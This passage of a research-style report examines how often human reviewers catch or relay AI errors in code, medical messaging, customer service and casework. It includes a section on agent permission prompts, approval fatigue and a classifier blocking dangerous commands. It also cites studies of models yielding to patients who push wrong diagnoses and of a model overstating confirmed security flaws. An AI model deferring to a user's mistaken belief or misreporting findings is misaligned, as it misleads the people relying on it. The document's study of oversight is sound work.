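| Lets another site trigger actions in a user's account | 96% | 95% |
| Does not properly check what users type in | 83% | 84% |

Gemini users reported adopting about 57 percent of its suggestions, whichever version they had. This acceptance rate does not show how secure their code was, since following Gemini's advice on passwords would probably have helped many of the developers who worked without it. Developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, but those with security experience did not. Among Gemini users, those with security experience scored slightly lower than those without it.

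Many of the flaws that survived in these studies were omissions. The profile page lacked a check on the user's identity, and in Mousavi's experiment four safeguards were missing from every program written for the task that needed them. Such a program may contain no wrong line for a reviewer to find, like the draft reply that leaves out the chest pain.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents can act as well as suggest text, so some ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. The company found that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an Anthropic figure that users approve 93 percent of requests, and a later Anthropic announcement, *Auto mode is now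 the default in Claude Code*, gives the figure as 97 percent.

If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A test with dangerous commands provides better evidence, and the software vendor Hyrax describes one in a blog post on Anthropic's change. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, which means a relay rate of 86 percent. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

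The people reviewing on their own let through 910 dangerous commands, about eight times as many as the classifier, which let through 116. If the two make mistakes independently, using both would let through about 100, only 16 fewer than the classifier alone. Anthropic sells the product and used its test results to justify asking for approval less often, and a full comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that each side blocked. But the gap is so large that a provider could hardly use routine approval as a reason to remove the filter.

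The testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. A short test of reviewers would not show this decline.

People can be much more selective when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task. According to Hyrax, users reject 39 percent of plans. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, so they don't show that people catch dangerous plans. But they suggest that people read plans more closely than single commands, so quoting one approval rate for a whole product is misleading.

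A single request may also lack the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a file to an auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private. The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this, half of which were unsafe. The volunteers approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary approval prompt, and 24 percent when they saw a display with the user's original instructions and the combined effect of the agent's steps.

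This relay rate of 55 percent is well below the 86 percent in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that the tasks were different. Another is that Hossain's volunteers made only twelve decisions each, so they had little time to get bored, and half of the requests were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. Volunteers also took longer with the better display, a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16. At that rate, 50 requests would take almost half an hour, which few programmers would want to spend on approvals.

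Some programmers review their assistant's work more closely on some tasks than on others. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent work without step-by-step approval on all his own code, but reviews each step when it comments on other teams' work. This protects his colleagues from careless comments, but the people who use his software depend more on whatever checks the code goes through afterwards.

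### Checks that run after the programmer

Code usually goes through several more checks than a live chat message before it reaches anyone. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. Scanners search the code for known kinds of security flaws, and in many firms a second programmer must review each change. That programmer can get tired or trust a suggestion because it is fluent, but neither fatigue nor fluency affects the automated checks.

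They add another factor to the arithmetic:

flaws reaching users = flawed suggestions × relay rate × share that later checks miss

If programmers relay 70 percent of flaws and later checks stop half of those, 35 percent reach users, and the permitted ratio rises from 1.4 to about 2.9. A firm with good checks could loosen the filter on suggestions considerably, but only for flaws that its checks can detect.

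Tests mostly show whether a program works. One of Perry's participants got a working but insecure answer from the assistant, wrote tests for it and submitted it when it passed. AI can also write the tests, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that AI-written tests catch fewer faults than human-written ones, even when they run and pass. If the same model writes the code and the tests, it may also miss the same problem in both.

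Scanners miss many flaws too. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that 90 pieces of AI-written code had security flaws, and the widely used scanner CodeQL found none of the flaws. Mousavi and colleagues tried a scanner before their experiment, but it could not reliably detect the flaws in the connection task, and they knew of no tool for the Gmail task. Sandoval and colleagues also gave up on automatic tools and had three people read the code together. This took 66 working hours for 63 programs, even though each program only implemented a shopping list.

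Asking a model to review the code separately takes less effort and often catches flaws. In *Broken by Default*, the models recognised 70 of 89 proven flaws when reviewing their own code. Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to improve the developers' programs after the experiment. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings but only 42 percent of the missing certificate checks. It also did not mention three of the safeguards missing from the Gmail programs.

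An AI reviewer also creates work for people, because each false alarm takes up some of the attention that the tool is supposed to save. *Vibe Coding* gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By February 2026, its developers had fixed more than 100 problems that AI tools had found, including some that ordinary scanners could not detect. But when Anthropic's Mythos model in May reported five security flaws as confirmed, the developers found that only one was real.

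A missing access check, like the one on the profile page, can get past all of these. In 2025, an error of this kind affected more than 170 apps built with Lovable, a service that creates apps from a description in plain language. Code with this error compiles and passes a test in which a user logs in and edits her own profile. A scanner may not flag anything because the error is a missing line. Many people who build apps this way can't read the code, so their approval adds little protection. A test that logs in as one user and tries to change another user's profile would expose the error. Someone has to think of that test, but it can then run automatically on every later change.

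## Whether end users catch errors when they get the output directly

Tests may still catch a programmer's mistake, but when a chatbot answers a patient directly, only the patient checks the answer after the filter. How much an intermediary helps depends on how often patients catch errors themselves, since a reviewer who misses most errors may still catch more than the patient would.

The physicians in Biro's simulation passed on about two thirds of the flawed drafts and stopped the rest. That review would still protect patients who act on everything their doctor sends, unless they would have ignored more than a third of the flawed drafts if a chatbot had sent them directly.

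Many people already get health information directly from AI chatbots. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of US adults had done so in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. If the answer is falsely reassuring, they may never raise the problem with a professional.

### Lay people with a chatbot

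*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a University of Oxford randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five levels of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups had to consult a language model. A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and websites they trusted.

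When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the participants with a model named a relevant condition, about 47 percent of the control group did.

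| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models did worse in conversation partly because participants did not tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

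Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out of their answers about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct. If everything on their lists came from the model, they kept about 68 percent of the correct conditions and 56 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 60 percent of each if they had picked at random.

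Although the 56 percent is lower than the physicians' two thirds, it doesn't show that lay people are the better check. A model that lists several possibilities is not recommending all of them, and participants avoided wrong suggestions mostly by dropping suggestions of every kind. That habit protects someone from wrong answers, but it would also make her ignore correct advice to call an ambulance.

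The trial took place in 2024, and current models know far more medicine, but this may not help much if people still leave out symptoms and overlook the right suggestion. Newer products also make mistakes, though how many depends on the test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026, underrated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that this much-quoted figure pools 16 variants of each case, and that on the basic versions the service underrated only one emergency out of four.

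A larger trial could show how lay people respond to wrong answers. In Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults judged a medical case on their own and then again with either DeepSeek or a search engine. Comparing each person's two answers could show how often people abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong suggestion. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. Capital Medical University's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, which has not started recruiting, will test whether a three-minute lesson helps people use ChatGPT and Gemini.

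### Whether lay people recognise a poor answer

The Oxford trial tested two abilities together, getting good advice out of a model and judging it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested only judgement. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that people had asked on a medical website. Four physicians graded these answers, and the researchers chose 30 good ones, 30 poor ones and 30 answers that doctors had written on the website. Ninety-six lay people then rated ten answers each without knowing who had written them.

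Participants considered 95 percent of the good AI answers valid, 87 percent of the poor ones and 81 percent of the doctors' answers. They therefore rejected only 13 percent of the poor answers, whereas Biro's physicians corrected about a third of the flawed drafts. If patients acted on 87 percent of the flaws from a chatbot and on every flaw a physician relayed, a filter in front of physicians could pass about 1.3 times as many flaws as one in front of patients, and patients would still act on the same number.

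The comparison is rough, because calling an answer valid is different from acting on it, and the graders were only doubtful about some of the "poor" answers. But participants also said they were about as likely to follow the poor advice as the good advice (3.85 and 4.00 on a five-point scale).

Professionals seem better than lay people at telling good answers from bad. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from three chatbots. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between chatbots, while the lay people rated all three favourably. The lay people also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, these patterns may not appear in a larger group, but lay people could plausibly trust a wrong answer because it is easier to read.

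### Patients who steer the model

A patient can also cause the error herself. Suppose she is sure that her chest pain is heartburn. She mentions last night's curry three times and the tightness in her arm once, and the model agrees that it is probably heartburn.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated such patients. A language model played the patient in 1,273 cases from a medical exam and talked with another model for three rounds. It described the case neutrally in one version, and in the other it favoured one of the exam's wrong answers and stressed whatever supported it, without hiding the rest. The second model then chose from the exam's four answers.

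| Model | Correct with a neutral patient | Correct with a patient who favoured a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

Each question had three wrong answers, so if a model's errors were random, a third of them would have matched the patient's favourite. The match was more frequent for every model with a reported figure, from 46.7 percent of errors for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0 percent for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. The figure for o1-mini is missing. Instructions to watch for the patient's bias made little difference.

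All these models are old, and o1-mini, the only one built for step-by-step reasoning, lost just two points, so current models may resist this kind of pressure well. The simulated patient was also unusually stubborn and used medical terms. Simulated patients can be a poor guide to real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more than the real participants did. The model and the participants also did well on different scenarios.

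When steering does happen, the patient is unlikely to notice the error because the answer confirms what she already believed. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, had 1,502 US adults rate advice that either matched common expectations or went against them. The surprising advice was also accurate, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux in a case where a heart attack was unlikely. On a five-point scale, participants rated its credibility 3.12 on average, and that of the expected advice 3.46. The gap was more than twice as large for the chest discomfort question as for one about diet. A patient who judges advice this way will sometimes reject a correct warning and accept a wrong answer that she suggested herself.

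### Whether a professional would give the model better information

A nurse can ask the patient follow-up questions, such as one about their arm. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new patients after reading each patient's referral letter and questioning them. In 66 cases, that diagnosis matched the one the doctors finally accepted.

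She could also add facts that the patient doesn't have. *Evaluation format* tested six leading models on the ChatGPT Health cases. Underrating the urgency is the more dangerous kind of error, and it accounted for 34 of the models' 110 errors when the cases included clinical data and 103 of 197 when they included only symptoms.

Putting the patient's words into medical language probably helps much less. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in 115,200 calls and found that how patients expressed themselves did not change the diagnosis.

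But when a professional relays the output, they often can't control what information the model receives. A patient portal's tool, for example, drafts a reply before the nurse sees anything. If the patient doesn't mention the pain in her arm, the draft won't either, and the nurse has to notice the gap and ask.

Zuo and colleagues tested something similar by having o1-mini choose the diagnosis from another model's conversation with the patient. When patients favoured a wrong answer, o1-mini was right in 85.1 percent of cases if it had talked with the patient itself, but in 72.8 percent if it read GPT-4o's conversations.

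An intermediary probably helps more when she writes the request herself, as a caseworker does when she asks a chatbot about a client. But a nurse who has already decided that the problem is heartburn could steer the model toward that answer, just as the patient did.

### The same advice under different names

People who are wary of AI may disregard some of a chatbot's errors without recognising them as errors. They could lose this protection when a nurse signs the same text.

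Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same answers to four patients' questions. Some were told that a physician had written the answers, some that an AI had, and some that a physician and an AI had worked together. Both groups told that AI was involved found the answers less reliable than the physician group did. In the second of the two experiments, they were also less willing to follow the answers, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. At 0.31, a randomly chosen person from the physician group would be more willing than one from an AI group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

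Landrum and colleagues also varied the source of the advice. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants' average agreement that the patient should take the advice was 3.36 when it came from a human nurse, 3.20 when it came from an "AI nurse" and 3.22 when it came from ChatGPT. People who were sceptical of medicine considered the AI nurse more competent than other participants did, so attributing advice to a human may not make everyone trust it more.

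These ratings help replace the invented figures in the earlier arithmetic, where patients acted on 60 percent of a chatbot's flaws and 90 percent of a nurse's. On Landrum's scale, converted to 0 to 100 percent, the human nurse scores about 79 percent and the AI sources about 73 or 74. At a relay rate of 70 percent, the permitted ratio is about 1.3 with these scores, compared with 0.95 with the invented figures and 1.4 if the source made no difference. This suggests that a nurse's signature does much less harm than the invented figures implied, although the scores are ratings of advice to a fictional patient and do not measure behaviour.

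However, the advice in both studies was sound, so the ratings show a general reluctance to follow AI, not an ability to spot its errors. Shekar and colleagues ran a further experiment that included poor answers, telling 100 people that each answer came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance, regardless of its true source. The "doctor" label raised trust in the good AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in the poor ones. If that is generally true, a doctor's signature mainly raises trust in good advice. But each combination of label and answer type had only about 110 ratings, too few to rule out a modest effect on the poor answers.

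The effect of a signature also depends on whether the patient knows that the nurse used AI. In Reis's experiments, participants trusted a physician working with AI no more than AI alone. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults were less willing to book an appointment with a physician who used AI, even for administrative work. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that other experiments have found no such penalty. So patients are probably a little less cautious when a professional sends AI advice without mentioning the AI. Disclosure may restore some of that caution, but it would also make patients more reluctant to follow good advice.

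Users who are cautious about AI answers catch errors only if they check them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people deal with wrong AI answers. They found that nearly all measure whether people relied on the answer, while few measure whether people doubted or checked it. Few studies directly examine chatbots that a company or clinic offers its own customers. A general warning that the AI can make mistakes had little effect. Cited sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A clinic should therefore not expect a general warning to get its patients to check the chatbot's answers.

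### Comparing the two routes on one task

No published study appears to have given the same flawed answers to end users both directly and through a worker. Researchers could plant errors in replies to patients' questions, send half of the replies straight to volunteers and half through nurses, and count how many errors the volunteers in each group acted on.

The nearest substitute is *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), which applies the same measures to lay people doing an art task and to dermatology professionals. Both groups gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer.

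| | Lay people, art | Professionals, dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing misleading advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after seeing it | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Switched to the right answer when the AI was right | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Misleading advice lowered the lay people's scores by 17.2 points and the professionals' by 7.1. If end users accept whatever the professional decides, a filter in front of the professionals could therefore pass about 2.4 times as many wrong suggestions as one in front of lay people before causing as many additional errors. This ratio is higher than the 1.3 from Shekar's and Biro's figures, partly because it leaves out mistakes that people would have made anyway.

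It may be too generous. The tasks differed, so the gap may come from the subject or the style of the advice as well as from training. The dermatology data appear to come from *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which notes that the dermatologists also trusted their AI less than the art participants did. The dermatologists rejected nearly all of its advice, including most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. The physicians in Chanda's study kept their own correct answer only 65 percent of the time, about as often as the lay people in the art task. A nurse given a finished draft may not have formed her own answer.

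Professionals can also miss evidence that an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians in the study gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. This happened regardless of how reliable the physicians thought the AI was.

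## Records from call centres and patient messaging in use

In most experiments so far, people knew researchers were studying them, and the AI was wrong far more often than a good product would be. Companies and hospitals that use these tools every day have logs of how workers treat suggestions meant for real customers and patients. The logs cover far more work than any experiment, but they mainly record how often workers use a suggestion and how quickly they reply, and rarely whether the suggestion was right.

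### Suggested replies in customer chats

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answer technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most agents work in the Philippines, and their customers are small businesses in the United States. An early tool built on a GPT model showed the agents suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. When it had too little training data for a situation, it suggested nothing and the agent had to reply without its help.

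About 1,600 agents got the tool, most of them in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. They started at different times because only two people taught the introductory course. The researchers could therefore compare each agent's work before and after, using colleagues who did not yet have the tool to allow for changes that affected everyone. The tool raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15 percent. The weakest fifth of agents improved by 36 percent, while the strongest fifth did not improve.

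Agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions on average. The tool's vendor counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Like the acceptance rates for code suggestions, this figure covers both good and bad suggestions, so it is not a relay rate.

The study measured quality in two ways. The share of chats that agents resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. The customer score, which is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not, hardly changed. So the tool did not noticeably harm service on average, but an average can hide errors that agents passed on to customers. If wrong suggestions had spoiled 2 percent of chats and good ones had rescued 3.3 percent, the resolution rate would still have risen by 1.3 points. Customers may also give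 a good rating before finding out that a plausible instruction doesn't work.

The best agents' resolution rates and customer scores fell slightly once they had the tool, yet they followed more of its suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents or tempted them to take the easier option. This is worrying because employers would trust these agents most as reviewers. But scores would also fall if adequate suggestions replaced excellent replies, so the decline doesn't prove that the agents passed on errors.

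Ni and colleagues found that on Taobao, the weakest fifth of workers followed the tool's suggestions 39 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the best fifth. Weak workers have the most to gain from a good suggestion, but they may also be the least able to recognise a bad one. If all five groups saw the same number of flawed suggestions and passed them on in proportion to how often they followed suggestions overall, the weakest fifth would account for about a third of the flawed suggestions passed on. An employer could therefore have reason to filter suggestions more strictly for new or struggling workers.

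Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. The agents got the AI tool on different dates, according to the appendix to the original paper, *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. With the tool's suggestions, they answered 22 percent faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions when the researchers rated them with a language model. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription ended up in a noticeably better mood. The mood of those with repeat complaints, for example about deliveries, barely improved, since a kinder message did not fix the problem.

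Zhang and Narayandas warn that the AI can make misleading suggestions if it fails to adapt to what a customer wants. Their measure of customers' mood is a poor way to detect such suggestions, because a customer who is told that a refund is coming will be pleased whether or not it is true.

They also found that when a chatbot had just failed to help customers, those customers became suspicious if the human agent replied very quickly, because they thought they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies restored their trust. But speed is one of the few clues that a reply may come from an AI, so a firm that delays its agents' replies to restore trust also makes customers less likely to doubt an AI suggestion that the agent sent without reading.

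Human handling also does not clearly lead to better ratings or faster service than letting an AI reply to customers directly under supervision. Wang and colleagues compared Taobao workers who handled every chat themselves with workers who supervised an AI and stepped in when necessary. The AI made service faster and did not materially change its quality. Workers who took over preserved quality when the AI could not solve the problem, but were less successful when the customer was already frustrated.

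No published call-centre study appears to count how many wrong suggestions workers pass on to customers.

### Staff who can check the AI against the call

Some workers have their own evidence of what the AI should have written. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent a week at a power company's call centre in southern China and interviewed 13 of its staff. The company's AI assistant transcribes calls as they happen, fills in forms and labels the customer's mood.

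Staff said the assistant split phone numbers into pieces, confused words that sound alike and often failed to understand Cantonese or strong accents. It might transcribe only the first 10 or 15 minutes of a call that lasted more than half an hour. It seemed to judge mood by volume, so most staff ignored the mood labels. A team leader said that if staff accepted the default entries in forms without checking them, "there will be many errors".

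An error in a form can harm a customer who never sees the form. The software uses the customer's address to choose a power supply unit, which affects who gets the job, so a wrong address could send the job to the wrong team.

These workers are in a good position to catch such errors because they have heard the customer and see mistakes often enough to expect them. When one worker's headset broke, he could speak but couldn't hear the customer, so he answered from the transcript on his screen. The transcript let him continue the call, but he would have had no way of knowing if it had left out a word.

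Interviews can reveal only the errors that staff noticed. Qin and colleagues did not analyse logs, so they could not say how many wrong entries stayed in the forms.

### How often clinicians use drafted replies

Logs from patient portals are more detailed. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it in an average of 20 percent of their replies, with each clinician counted equally regardless of how many replies they wrote. Across all 9,621 replies with an available draft, the share was about 14 percent. In primary care, pharmacists used 44 percent of their drafts and nurses used 11 percent.

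The drafts did not save the Stanford clinicians any time, but those who answered the surveys reported less mental effort and less exhaustion. The surveys measured workload, so they can't show whether the drafts helpfully spared clinicians the work of finding words or whether clinicians were putting less effort into checking, which would be worrying.

A New York health system had a similar experience. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health workers from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4 percent of drafts, and use rose from 12 to 20 percent as the hospital improved the instructions to the model. The software wrote a draft for every message, but 80 percent of messages got no reply. If the 19.4 percent is a share of replies, as at Stanford, only about 4 in 100 drafts became the start of a message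 to a patient. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those written from scratch. Time spent reading unused drafts often cancelled out this saving.

Clinicians who start from a draft may use little of it. At the Dutch hospital that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied, clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, or 58 percent. In 302 of those, less than a tenth of the text in the draft and the final reply matched, though some of these clinicians may have clicked the wrong button. The other 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept more of the draft.

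*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of drafted replies, but only seven took place in live record systems. One of those seven, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024), reported the lowest use of the drafts.

| Study | Clinicians | Drafts used | Other findings |
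|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, Stanford | 162 | 20% | No time saved |
| NYU Tandon, New York | 75 | 19.4% | Replies about 7% faster when they started from a draft |
| English and colleagues, Colorado | 119 | 12% | More than 90% of nurses thought drafts improved efficiency, empathy and tone |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, Netherlands | 100 | 58% | Most of these drafts almost completely rewritten |

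All of these hospitals used GPT-4, which is now an old model, so clinicians may well use more of the drafts from today's models. The studies in Hu's review measured the quality of drafts, how often clinicians used them, how long replies took and what people thought of them. Hu and colleagues list no count of flawed drafts that clinicians sent.

### What clinicians change in a draft

Most of the edits clinicians make to drafts may have nothing to do with errors, so heavy editing doesn't prove that they check drafts carefully. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors mainly adapted generic answers to local practice and their patients' expectations, and they often had to shorten the polished language and make it more conversational. They also found occasional factual errors.

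Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing AI drafts of replies to patients would need. They collected 146,000 patient messages with clinicians' replies from one US hospital system and used nearly all of them to train models. For 700 other messages, they calculated what a clinician would have to add to and delete from the AI draft to turn it into the reply that a clinician had written without it. The hospital did not use the models for live messages, although Dartmouth's article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reads as if physicians had edited the drafts at work.

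The best model's drafts would have saved about 26 percent of the editing. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as another's draft, it saved 24 percent. Competent clinicians therefore differ from each other about as much as the best model differs from them. A clinician may rewrite three quarters of a draft to correct serious mistakes or simply because they prefer to say something else, and the amount of editing would be the same.

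The drafts' one consistent weakness was asking too little about symptoms. Clinicians asked about them in 36 percent of their replies, and models without special instructions or training did so in 2 percent. The gap is probably smaller in everyday work, since paid experts with guidelines wrote many of the clinicians' replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI advised her on adjusting her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

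This physician thought of pregnancy without first reading a draft. A physician who starts with a fluent paragraph about diet might not think of it. In Biro's simulation, most physicians who saw drafts with a similar omission did not add the missing information, but nobody has compared replies written with and without a draft to the same messages.

An experiment at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, simulated patient messaging. Six radiation oncologists answered questions from 100 invented cancer patients without AI, and later edited GPT-4's answers to such questions. The study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found that the edited replies were closer in length and content to the AI's drafts than to the replies the physicians had written themselves. The drafts explained more and gave fewer direct instructions, and the physicians often kept the explanations.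 The edited replies therefore differed from what the physicians would have written on their own, even though the physicians were free to change every word.

The difference could be an improvement, since patients may benefit from more explanation. But the oncologists judged that 7.1 percent of the drafts could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6 percent could be fatal. The most common reason was that the draft did not convey how urgently the patient needed care. A physician who keeps a draft's educational content and calm tone may also keep this omission. The percentages describe the drafts before editing, so they don't measure how often physicians passed the flaws on to patients.

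According to Hu's review, physicians in the published examples from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) kept the drafts' pleasantries but substantially edited the rest. Physicians in the study spent more time reading after they got the tool. They may have been reviewing the drafts carefully, or the increase may reflect having two texts to read instead of one.

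### A chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles

The experiment with 125 caseworkers in California was part of a project that also tried out a chatbot in real casework. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Nava, the company that built the chatbot, evaluated it with university researchers.

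The chatbot had strict safeguards even though only caseworkers saw its answers. It drew only on sources the team had approved in advance, and linked to them. When a question was outside its scope, it replied that it didn't know or gave a link to the topic. This protects clients from invented rules, but a caseworker who often gets such a reply may stop asking.

About 65 percent of caseworkers with access used the chatbot, and they asked it an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use declined during the pilot. It was higher in organisations where caseworkers dealt with many new clients quickly than in those where they managed the same cases for a long time. If quick intake also leaves caseworkers less time to check the chatbot's answers, use was higher in the organisations with weaker review.

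The decline is hard to interpret. Caseworkers may have stopped asking the chatbot because they caught it making mistakes, because they had learned the rules or because they forgot it was there. Only the first reason would be evidence of vigilance. Chen and colleagues found the heaviest users at sites with active training, support from colleagues and regular encouragement from the organisation, so habit and management probably mattered a great deal.

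The pilot was too small to produce a reliable relay rate. Even if all 61 caseworkers had access, they asked only about 560 questions. If 4 percent of the answers were flawed, as in the clinic example, caseworkers saw about 22 flawed answers.

### Why low use does not prove careful review

Clinicians who ignore four drafts out of five may look like strict reviewers. But a clinician who always writes her own replies stops every flawed draft without having noticed a single flaw. To see what low use contributes, split the relay rate into two parts:

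relay rate = share of flawed drafts used × share of those left uncorrected

Suppose clinicians start from 20 percent of drafts, regardless of quality, and miss two thirds of the flaws in them, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did. The relay rate is then 0.20 × 0.67, or about 13 percent. By the break-even formula, a filter on drafts sent to these clinicians could pass 7.5 times as many flaws as a filter on messages sent directly to patients.

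This apparently strong case for a looser filter depends on clinicians not using the product. If the hospital improves the drafts' style and use rises to 60 percent, the relay rate becomes 40 percent and the permitted ratio falls to 2.5. A filter that was safe when use was low could then be much too loose, even though clinicians would be checking as well as before. In New York, use rose by two thirds within a year. A provider that relies on low use would have to measure again whenever use changes.

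Clinicians are also selective about which drafts they use. The New York health workers preferred drafts that were short, readable and full of information, and support staff liked a warm tone. A draft can have all these qualities and still recommend ibuprofen to a patient with bad kidneys. Low use doesn't protect the patients whose clinicians do use drafts if the flawed ones read as well as the good ones. If flawed drafts read better, for example because they leave out complications, clinicians will use them more often.

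As with code suggestions, a very low rate of use does not rule out a high relay rate for flawed drafts. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. If 4 percent of all drafts were flawed, up to 65 percent of the flawed ones could still have gone out almost unedited, but only if every draft sent that way was flawed.

A draft may still influence a clinician who doesn't use it. At the Dutch hospital, the clinician saw the draft next to the patient's message before choosing to write in an empty box. She could then write every word herself and still repeat a wrong dose from the draft, and a log would count the draft as unused.

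### Records that would give a true relay rate

Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, had advisers try AI-drafted letters that confirm the advice a client has received. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that more than 45 percent of over 500 letters were ready to send unchanged and another 47 percent needed only two or three minutes of editing. If the advisers decided which letters were ready, a letter with an error they missed counts as a success, so any figure for how many drafts can be passed on needs a check by someone who did not approve the letters.

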